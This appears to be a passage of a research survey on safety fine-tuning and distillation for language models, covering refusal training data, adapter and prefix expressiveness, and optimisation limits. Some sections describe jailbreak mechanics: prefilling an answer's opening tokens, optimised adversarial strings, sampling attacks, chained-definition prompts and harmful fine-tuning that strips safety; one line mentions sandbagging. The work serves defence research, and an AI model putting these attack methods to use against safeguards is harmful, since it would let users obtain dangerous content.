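| Learner | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Safety of ordinary version |
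|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 85.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 88.0 |

After training, the smallest learner was within 6 points of the largest on safety but 33 points behind on reasoning. The limits on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics seem to have little effect on its ability to refuse these requests.

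A larger training set did not make up for worse data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples, as distilling long safety reasoning from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues trained two of the learners on different sets and measured their average safety.

| Training set | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.1 | 67.1 |
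| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with middling scores | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3 | 93.3 |

Using 40 times as many SafeChain examples added only 5.2 and 3.5 points, while better examples added more than 20. This is strong evidence that the problem isn't simply a shortage of demonstrations. A supporter of the data view can reply that the result shows how much data quality matters, and that the 1,000 examples were selected from 41,000.

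Another experiment complicates the selection view. Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from their examples and left only the answers. If training merely selected a refusal the learner already had, a plain refusal should work about as well as one with reasoning. But the smallest learner's safety reached only 54.1%, compared with 90.3% with reasoning. Safety fell by 14 points for the 7-billion-parameter learner and 5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller learners may have needed the content of the reasoning, or answers without it may have clashed with their habit of reasoning first.

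Plain answers worked slightly better than reasoned ones for the ordinary versions of these three models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, reached 97.5% with plain answers and 93.8% with reasoning. This is what the selection view predicts for models that have already learned to refuse.

Avoiding needless refusals was again harder than refusing harmful requests. Two of the learners trained on STAR-1 answered an average of only 68.9% of borderline but harmless prompts. Adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones to the training data raised this to 78.1%, but average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

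### One hundred requests, or one example

*SafeSteer* needs even less data, and its teacher has no knowledge that the learner lacks. The teacher is a copy of the learner with a vector added to its activations to push it towards refusing. The researchers computed the vector from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. They then trained the learner on its own answers to 100 harmful requests, adjusting only the probabilities of 50 tokens associated with refusal.

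The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers on seven safety tests, with each model always choosing its most probable next token. It also shows how the untrained models did with a safety instruction in the prompt.

| Learner | Before training | With a safety instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.59 | 4.46 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26 | 2.44 | 4.06 |
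| Llama 3 8B | 3.75 | 0.69 | 3.54 |

Average scores on general tests changed by less than a point. But these models had already had safety training, and all started below 6%. *SafeSteer* states that the method requires a model that can already refuse, which rules out purely pretrained models. The results therefore show that 100 requests can strengthen an existing habit of refusing, but not that they can create one.

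The same limit applies to the results of *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which studied five safety-trained models that later fine-tuning had made less safe. Training on a single safety example fully restored their safety within a few epochs, however many harmful examples had caused the damage. One example cannot contain a safety policy, so the harmful fine-tuning must have left most of the earlier policy intact.

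If demonstrations only select a policy the learner already has, the teacher need not be stronger than the learner. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that demonstrations from a weaker model can help restore abilities that a model was withholding.

### Looking for the behaviour before training

A learner can pick up something new from a few examples, particularly when they include a stronger teacher's reasons, so success with a small dataset does not prove that training selected a behaviour the learner already had. A more direct test is to look for the behaviour before training, by prompting the learner or by sampling many answers to each request.

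If the untrained learner gives an acceptable answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If the learner has probability p = 0.05 of giving an acceptable answer on each attempt, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of including one, and training has to make an existing behaviour more common. If p is one in a million, 60 attempts will almost certainly fail, and training has to do something closer to building a new behaviour. There is no sharp line between these cases because a language model assigns nearly every text some tiny probability. Researchers should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance.

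The test also has to include harmless requests, since almost any model can refuse everything if told to. A prompt that spells out the developer's rules is a weak test because it supplies part of the policy it is supposed to reveal. Repeated sampling is also a weak test if a separate judge picks out the safe answers, because the judge rather than the learner is then separating safe from unsafe. Failing to find the behaviour does not prove its absence, since a better prompt might have worked.

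On three of the four models in the *SafeSteer* table, a written instruction reduced harmful answers more than training did. Those three models could clearly reach the lower rate without training. However, the table covers only harmful requests, so it does not show how many harmless ones the instruction made the models refuse.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) builds its training data in a similar way. It gives the learner harmful requests with an instruction to refuse, filters the answers with a safety classifier, and trains the learner on those that remain. A 1.5-billion-parameter learner distilled from R1 improved in both safety and reasoning when trained on its own answers, and it gained more reasoning ability relative to safety than it did from an 8-billion-parameter teacher's answers. The instruction and the filter still determine which requests call for refusal, but the learner can reason towards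 a refusal without another model's demonstrations.

Bianchi and colleagues found a sign that the learner also already has some of the judgement needed to reject hateful claims. The model they trained without safety data would write hateful arguments when told to, but it usually gave safe answers when they put the same claims to it as questions beginning "Do you think that".

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a small classifier that predicted with high accuracy, from a reasoning model's internal state, whether the model would refuse. But the examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts and the examples of compliance all came from harmless ones, so the classifier may have detected harmful subjects rather than an upcoming refusal. Even so, the model's internal state must contain some signal that separates the two kinds of prompt, and selective refusal requires such a signal.

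### Does training select more than an opening?

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave 330 harmful instructions to two pretrained models that had received no safety training. In some runs, they also supplied the first words of the answer.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
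| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few opening words were enough to get mostly harmless answers, which supports the claim that pretraining teaches a model how to continue a refusal. This fits the condition stated in *SafeSteer* if a pretrained model can finish a refusal but seldom starts one. But the researchers supplied these openings only for harmful requests, so the experiment does not show that the models could tell when to refuse.

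Qi and colleagues also draw an objection from this result. If a refusal needs only the right opening, training can produce refusals by changing the opening and little else. They compared the two pretrained models with their safety-trained versions on harmful answers and found that the output probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Once a harmful answer has begun, such training leaves the rest of it almost as likely as before.

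Suppose training cuts the probability of opening with "Sure" from 0.9 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of a harmful continuation after "Sure" at 0.95. The probability of the whole answer, the product of the two, falls from 0.86 to about 0.001. An attacker who can supply "Sure" still gets the harmful continuation 95% of the time.

Ordinary demonstrations encourage this shortcut because hardly anyone writes an answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 examples of such answers. The learner was trained to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer in half of the training cases, and from the start in the other half. To preserve its usefulness, they also trained it on its own answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often attacks on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded before and after this extra training.

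| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying how the model samples its words | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%, and other abilities changed little.

A proponent of the selection view can reply that the same small learner could represent a much more robust policy, and that 256 examples were enough to bring it out. On this view, the earlier demonstrations selected the wrong policy because they never showed a recovery. But this explanation still implies a data limit, because thousands more ordinary refusals would not have shown a recovery either.

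Even after the remedy, the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Before the remedy, six training steps on 100 such examples had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. If a few examples are enough to select a safe policy, the same may be true of an unsafe one.

### Why the same examples help some learners and not others

A second objection is that if a safe policy is already within the learner, it should be easy to select in any capable model. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, fine-tuned several reasoning models on STAR-1 and scored them from 0 to 1 on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 rose from 0.37 to 0.76, while IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview gained only 0.02.

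Granite started with a higher score, which left less room for improvement. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model overtook it after training. Jia and colleagues suggest that the examples suited the Qwen model better than Granite, since R1 had written them and had also taught the Qwen model. In support, they found that the Qwen model gave higher probabilities than Granite did to the least predictable parts of the examples. However, Granite also differs in its architecture and pretraining, and the measurement does not show which of these differences mattered.

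Reinforcement learning on the same requests, with a separate model scoring Granite's own answers, raised its average safety score by more than 0.05. Granite could therefore represent a somewhat safer policy than the one the demonstrations produced. This supports only a weaker form of the selection view, in which a few examples are enough if they suit the learner. The gain was small, so it does not rule out a limit on what Granite can represent.

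Even a learner from the right family did not benefit from every dataset. In Jia and colleagues' tests, training on SafeChain left the distilled Qwen model's AttaQ score unchanged at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49. Wang and colleagues had used different tests and found that SafeChain improved the same distilled model by 25 points. The results may also differ because Jia and colleagues trained on SafeChain for only one epoch to avoid damaging the models' reasoning.

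A developer's choice of training requests can matter even when every answer is the same. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted harmful requests by whether a model already refused them, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely made three models safer than training on those it already refused.

They then developed a finer way to choose examples, which compares the model's internal state for its own answer with its state for a safe one. They tested it while fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven ordinary tasks, which can weaken a model's safety. With safety examples making up an extra 1% of the data, attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time when the examples were random and 13.7% when the researchers chose them this way. The model may already have been able to refuse, but it still needed examples of the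 requests it was getting wrong.

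## How far the learner's policy class can be enlarged

The same network can have several policy classes, although the capacity view treats the class as fixed by the network's size. A 7-billion-parameter model has one policy class if training can change every parameter, a smaller one if training can change only a few thousand, and a different one if the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The developer chooses among these, so some limits that appear to come from the learner are due to the method.

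### Adapters

The most common way to train a small part of a network is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r, and A is r × d_in. The scale α is fixed, and the rank r is usually small. A takes r weighted sums of the layer's input, and B multiplies each sum by its own fixed pattern and adds the results to the output. A rank-1 adapter can therefore add only one pattern, scaled by one weighted sum of the input.

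A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16,777,216 weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable numbers, and a rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many, 131,072, which is 0.8% of the number of weights in the matrix.

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out what rank is enough to turn a frozen network into any given target. For simple fully connected networks of width D, with L layers in the frozen network and a smaller number L̄ in the target, an exact match exists if

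$$r \;\ge\; D\cdot\frac{\bar L}{L}$$

Extra depth helps because several frozen layers can together imitate one target layer, and their corrections add up. With a width of 16, four frozen layers and two target layers, rank 8 is enough to imitate the target. In simulations of this size, the error was close to zero at rank 8 and above. At lower ranks, the bound on the remaining error depends on the largest differences that the adapters leave uncorrected.

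For transformers, an adapter rank of half the embedding size (the number of values that represent each token) is enough to match any target model of the same size. With an embedding size of 4,096, the rank is 2,048, and the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 trainable numbers, exactly as many as the matrix itself. The adapters therefore have fewer trainable numbers than the full model only because some matrices need no adapter. A safe policy is probably much closer to the starting model than an arbitrary target would be, so a far lower rank may be enough. The theorem does not cover whether training would find the right adapter.

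The choice of which parameters to train can matter more than the number trained. Zeng and Lee prove that if the first layer of a random network is frozen, no change to the later layers can make the network match even a one-layer target.

### When the demonstrations outgrow the adapter

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On instruction and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so within the range tested, limited capacity looked more like inefficient training than a strict representational limit.

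A rough calculation shows when an adapter is likely to run out of capacity. Earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and the text in typical training sets has a loss of about 1 bit per token. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix in Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million parameters in total, so they could memorise about 6 million tokens. A thousand safety demonstrations of 500 tokens each would use a twelfth of that capacity. The 1.2 million reasoning examples in OpenThoughts, at about 11,600 tokens each, total 14 billion tokens, which is ten times what rank-256 adapters with 700 million parameters could memorise. These figures overstate the capacity needed, because a learner can pick up a general rule without memorising every example.

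*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured storage directly by training adapters on random tokens. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory. On a network of 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.40. An adapter with about 37,000 parameters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one of nearly the same size on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, stored 2.03.

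In one experiment by Tan and colleagues, a detail of the method could easily be mistaken for a limit of the network. A rank-16 adapter on a frozen random network stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, which suggested that adapters need a pretrained network. But the random network's output layer was scaled so low that no token could get a probability above about 2%. When they also trained the output scale, a single extra number, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a pretrained network.

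### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made adapters far smaller than rank-1 adapters. Their method, TinyLoRA, builds the correction from fixed matrices and trains only how much of each to add. Layers can share these amounts, so the whole adapter can be a single trained number. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several of the model's answers to the same problem.

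| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration does not mark which of its features matter, so the learner has to store the irrelevant ones too. A reward carries much less information, but all of it concerns success. So a learner with a tiny adapter might use up its capacity on the teacher's phrasing before it has learned when to refuse.

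Tan and colleagues found direct support for this. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as GRPO. When they planted two-digit secrets in the training answers, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits. GRPO stored none, because the model hardly ever wrote the secrets itself and so received no reward for them. For the same reason, GRPO would not teach a safe response that the learner never produces on its own, whereas a demonstration could.

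The 13-parameter result calls for some caution. Morris and colleagues also report a starting score of 88.2% for the same model, taken from earlier work. By that baseline, reinforcement learning gained about 4 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The result is more convincing across six mathematics tests, where reinforcement learning with 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion were trained. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters to perform as well. The reinforcement and supervised learners also differed in both training method and the source of their solutions, since the supervised learner trained on solutions it had not written.

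An adapter this small probably selects abilities that the model already has. Its thirteen 16-bit numbers can represent at most 2^208 policies. With so few policies, the earlier bound for a teacher within the class requires about 30,000 demonstrations to reach a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01, instead of the trillions required when every parameter could change. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA because its small policy class gives guarantees tight enough to be informative. The smaller class reduces the data limit but increases the representational limit, because it is much less likely to contain the teacher.

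A developer can also enlarge the class during training. *BoostLoRA* (2026) trains a series of tiny adapters, each on the examples the current model still gets wrong, and adds their corrections together. Twenty rounds at rank 2 can produce a combined correction of rank 40. But higher rank does not always help. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), high-rank adapters collapsed abruptly under one reinforcement learning set-up. Thinking Machines Lab had seen no such collapse, and *Structure Over Scale* attributes the difference to batch size, learning-rate schedule and other training choices.

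### Prompts and prefixes

Prompt tuning freezes the network and trains only a few vectors placed before the request, which act like words from outside the model's vocabulary. Prefix tuning adds trained vectors at every layer. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that such vectors leave part of the model's behaviour unchanged, however well they are trained.

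In an attention layer, each position i divides its attention among the tokens j in proportion to exp(s_ij), where s_ij is a score calculated from the two positions. A one-vector prefix adds a competitor with score s_i0, so the attention to token j becomes

$$A'_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}=(1-A'_{i0})\,A_{ij}$$

where A_ij is the attention without the prefix. Every token in the request loses the same fraction. Suppose the layer gives 60% of its attention to "wifi" and 20% to "neighbour's". If a prefix takes half of all the attention, they are left with 30% and 10%, still three to one. The layer's output becomes a mixture of its old output and a fixed vector. If refusing correctly depends on this layer paying more attention to whose network it is than to the word "wifi", no prefix in that layer will bring it about.

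Petrov and colleagues showed the consequences in small transformers. They trained one to sort digits in ascending order, which it did by attending to the smallest digits first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but training only a prefix resulted in 0% accuracy. They trained another on four tasks without telling it which one to do, so it chose each about a quarter of the time. With a trained prefix, it could then do any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

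A larger model trained on the same four tasks could combine two of them. With a prefix, it sorted digits and added one to each with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A rank-1 LoRA adapter with as many trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92% accuracy on that task, so the prefix did not fail because it had too few parameters.

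These results suggest a test for the selection view. If a short learned prefix makes a model behave safely, the model probably already had the necessary abilities. Petrov and colleagues reason similarly about jailbreaks. If prompts can hardly teach new skills, then a prompt that makes a safety-trained model behave badly shows that training hid the bad behaviour without removing it.

The theorem covers one layer at a time. A prefix in a lower layer can change attention in higher layers by changing their input. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeats the theorem with this restriction. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention considerably in real language models but still perform badly, and concludes that fixed attention does not cause the poor performance. One alternative explanation it describes is a trade-off in prefix length, where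 a long prefix leaves the request with too little influence and a short one has little effect.

Other papers also find limits on what prompts can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no prompt can make a single-layer transformer memorise certain small datasets, and that a shortage of trainable parameters is not the reason. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) pretrains a network to predict tosses of coins with any bias, then tries to adapt it to coins that have one of only two biases. No prompt can make its predictions optimal for these coins, because evidence in the prompt narrows the network's estimate to a single bias and cannot leave two separate ones open. Changing the weights allows more flexibility.

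### Written reasoning

A transformer applies a fixed number of layers before it produces each token, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. This matters when each step of a problem depends on the previous one. For example, a jailbreak might define a harmless-looking word by a second word, the second by a third, and so on until the last stands for an explosive. A model that has to answer immediately may run out of layers before it reaches the end of the chain.

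*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates. If the number of layers and the precision of the arithmetic stay fixed as inputs grow, a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can compute only what circuits of fixed depth can. Such circuits cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

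If the transformer may write T intermediate tokens before answering, it can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the proof, it evaluates one gate per token. At each step, attention looks up the values of the gate's two inputs, a feed-forward layer calculates the result, and the model writes that result as the next token. Later steps can read the result directly, so the chain of operations can grow with the text while the number of layers stays the same. The single extra token in the two-flag example also carried a result forward, which a row of dots would not do.

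Letting the learner write a few reasoning steps before it answers enlarges its policy class only slightly. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a fixed-depth circuit can try every possible token sequence in parallel. Ten binary tokens, for example, allow only 1,024 sequences. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) likewise finds that logarithmically many steps add little power, while a number proportional to the input length adds more.

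Reasoning in a demonstration also gives the learner more information, which could explain why it helps even if the policy class stays the same. Li, Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by training three groups of small transformers to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects. The first group was trained only on the final answers. The second was also trained to predict the intermediate results, but could not read them back as input when computing the answer. The third wrote out the intermediate results and then used them to compute the answer. Only the third group did well, while accuracy in the other two stayed mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. On addition modulo 7, which a shallow network can do in parallel, the second group also did well unless the inputs were long.

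Demonstrations that include the steps can therefore teach a policy that the learner could not carry out in a single pass. A teacher with more layers might follow the chain of definitions without writing out the steps, and a smaller learner trained only on the teacher's refusals could not copy this. The same learner might succeed if the demonstrations spelled out each substitution.

Most refusals in current safety tests probably need far fewer steps than this. The smallest learner trained on STAR-1 became much less safe without the reasoning, but the loss of the explanations is at least as likely a cause as the loss of computation. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training on more steps can make a model worse, as the experiments with small learners and long reasoning showed.

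### Making the class smaller on purpose

Enlarging the class also gives training more ways to damage what the model already does well. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed two ways of preserving safety while fine-tuning an aligned model on a new task. In the first, training also penalises poor performance on a set of safety examples:

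$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

The loss of safety shrinks as the weight λ grows and as the safety examples become more like the original safety data. The bound on lost capability grows with λ, but it includes only requests that appear in both the task data and the safety data. If no requests appear in both, the bound is zero and the two aims need not conflict. The theorem assumes that the model can represent all the desired behaviours, so it does not cover a small network that can achieve one aim but not both.

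The second method needs no safety examples. It keeps the parameters within a distance ε of the aligned model's parameters θ_s:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_s\|\le\varepsilon$$

Keeping the parameters within a distance ε of the aligned model's parameters shrinks the set of policies that training may choose. If moving the parameters by one unit can raise the safety loss by at most K, the safety loss rises by at most Kε. For example, with K = 2 and ε = 0.05, the increase is at most 0.1. Any fault in the aligned model may remain.

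The corresponding theorem guarantees an improvement on the task that does not depend on ε, but this is correct only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to contain the training step used in the proof. This step is as long as the task gradient divided by a constant for the curvature of the loss. In a narrower neighbourhood, the guaranteed improvement shrinks towards zero with ε, since at ε = 0 the model does not change.

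Chen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, then fine-tuned it on other datasets. With the first method, the model lost the least capability when the new task was editing code, which overlaps little with Orca's requests. The second method kept the loss on Orca low but improved the model less on the new tasks. The experiment is a reasonable check of the mathematics, but it measured "safety" as log loss on ordinary instructions, so it did not test how the model handled harmful requests.

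In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested harmful requests in the opposite situation, where the model can already reason and has to learn to refuse. They trained three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers made them about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning. Limiting rank differs from limiting distance because a rank-1 change can be large, but both remove most of the ways training could do harm.

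Their analysis of a simplified linear model suggests when an adapter can learn a new behaviour while preserving an old ability. The adapter needs enough rank for the new behaviour, and any extra rank harms the old ability, though less so if that ability is spread over many dimensions. Consistent with this, adapters lost their advantage when the ability to preserve was ordinary instruction following instead of reasoning. The safety tests contained only harmful requests and no jailbreaks. They show that a rank-one update to each matrix is enough to learn to refuse such requests, but distinguishing borderline requests may take a higher rank.

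### Limits that need a larger model

The developer can allow more of the network to change if a learner fails because its prefix cannot redirect attention, its adapter's rank is too low, or its parameters must stay too close to their starting point. If the learner fails because it has to answer immediately, the developer can let it write out its reasoning first and include reasoning steps in the demonstrations. Neither change requires a larger model, but either may make training harder or more likely to damage other abilities.

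Written steps do not give a model more storage. At 4 bits per parameter, roughly what Tan and colleagues measured for full fine-tuning of their small network, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could hold about 750 megabytes. If recognising every dangerous request takes more facts than fit in that space alongside everything else the model has to know, the developer must supply the missing facts with the request or use a larger model. Written steps do not replace width either. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed polynomial number of steps, transformers whose embedding size grows polynomially with input length can solve problems that transformers whose embedding size grows only logarithmically cannot. A larger model may also be the only option when there is no time to write out steps, as when a safety filter has to judge each message in a single pass.

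## Whether training fails to find policies the learner could represent

A larger model is a waste of money if the smaller one could already represent a good policy but training failed to find it. Some of the evidence for the capacity gap suggests that this happens, since the same network sometimes learned a better policy from a weaker teacher. The clearest tests use a learner that can certainly represent the target.

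### Two older experiments

When deep networks began to beat shallow ones, one explanation was that shallow networks could not represent what deep ones learned. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, tested this on TIMIT, a set of speech recordings where the task is to identify each basic sound. They trained some networks with one hidden layer on the correct labels and others on the combined output scores of nine deep networks, using the same 1.1 million inputs for both. The table gives error rates on new speech.

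| Network | Parameters | Trained on labels | Trained on the teacher's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 hidden units | 12 million | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 hidden units | 180 million | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Deep | 12 million | 21.9% | |
| Deep, convolutional | 13 million | 19.5% | |
| Nine deep networks, the teacher | 125 million | 18.5% | |

The smaller shallow network could represent a policy as good as that of a deep network of the same size, but training on labels had not found it. A representational limit therefore did not prevent the shallow network from reaching that accuracy. Optimisation was not necessarily at fault, because a teacher's scores for every possible sound carry more information than a single label.

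Ba and Caruana's training method provides better evidence about optimisation. Their largest shallow networks took weeks to train, so they inserted 250 linear units between the input and the hidden layer. This change removed some of the policies the network could represent and added none, yet training became much faster.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the learner the same architecture as its teacher, so the learner could represent the teacher exactly by using the teacher's own parameters. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. After 300 passes through the data, the learner chose the same category as its teacher on only 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, it agreed on 83%. Switching to Adam, another common optimiser, lowered agreement.

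They then moved the learner's starting point towards the known solution:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

The learner still settled on a poor solution with λ at 0.25 or below, but it reached nearly 100% agreement at 0.375. The policy class, the data and the loss were the same throughout, so only the path of training can explain the difference.

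More data did not solve the problem. In a similar experiment with a larger network, adding synthetic images raised the learner's agreement with its teacher on new images, but agreement never reached 80%. Agreement on the training images also fell, because the learner had more images to fit. A developer who saw only the improvement on new images might conclude that the learner needed still more data.

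A learner can perform well without imitating its teacher closely. When Stanton and colleagues used a small amount of data to distill a network into one with the same architecture, the learner was more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot have copied the teacher exactly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a similarly weak link between agreement with the teacher and performance in language models. Stanton and colleagues' image classifiers started from random parameters, whereas a language model starts fine-tuning from a trained state that may be much closer to a good solution.

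### Losing mathematics by training on chat

Starting from a trained model brings a different risk, because fine-tuning can make the learner worse at something it already does well. In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of general chat requests. They then gave each learner 200 problems from each of four tests. The learners mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, which requires long reasoning.

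The researchers tested four explanations for the learners' loss of ability. Qwen models lost ability even when they trained on answers from stronger teachers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which should not happen if the loss came from copying a weaker teacher's ability. A line fitted to all the teacher-learner pairs also predicted a substantial loss when teacher and learner were equally capable.

The improbability of a teacher's answers only weakly predicted the damage from training on them. Lists of three-digit numbers written by another model were even less probable to the learners than chat, yet did much less harm. These results count against another possible explanation, that improbable text does damage by forcing large, erratic changes to the parameters.

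The researchers trained learners on a mixture of the learners' own answers and a teacher's, with a different label in the prompt for each source. The learners got worse at mathematics only under the teacher's label. Training therefore did not simply add noise to the parameters either, since noise should hurt a learner in every context.

They therefore favour a fourth explanation, that the learner adopts a style of reasoning it cannot use well. For example, Qwen models normally set out their mathematics in a particular format, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Starting an answer with a passage the learner had written before training restored much of its performance. Qwen3 models can reason before answering or skip that step. They kept their ability if the training examples contained no reasoning and the researchers switched reasoning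 back on for the test.

The best evidence came from a second, short round of training. The researchers trained each learner on a small number of chat answers it had written before it was trained on the teacher's demonstrations. Most learners quickly recovered their mathematical ability. A few chat answers cannot teach competition mathematics, so the ability must have remained in the network. This could also explain some of the losses that Kajitsuka and colleagues observed in small learners.

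Reinforcement learning restored the ability only in some cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly when the researchers trained all its parameters. All the learners in the main recovery test had trained on answers from the same small Llama model, so it is less certain that damage from a much stronger teacher is as easy to undo.

Some of the damage may come from how hard the developer trains. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a lower learning rate avoids much of the loss in general capabilities when a model is fine-tuned for a specialised field. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on how far its policy moves from the starting model's on the new task. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find a policy close to the starting one, while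 supervised fine-tuning can end up at a distant one that does the new task equally well.

### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation keeps training close to what the learner already writes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version:

1. The learner writes an answer to a request.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given to each token, given the text before it.
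3. Each token receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of the learner's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. An update makes tokens with high penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely. The learner then writes new answers.

Averaged over the learner's own answers, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

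where π_T is the teacher. This is the KL divergence with the learner first.

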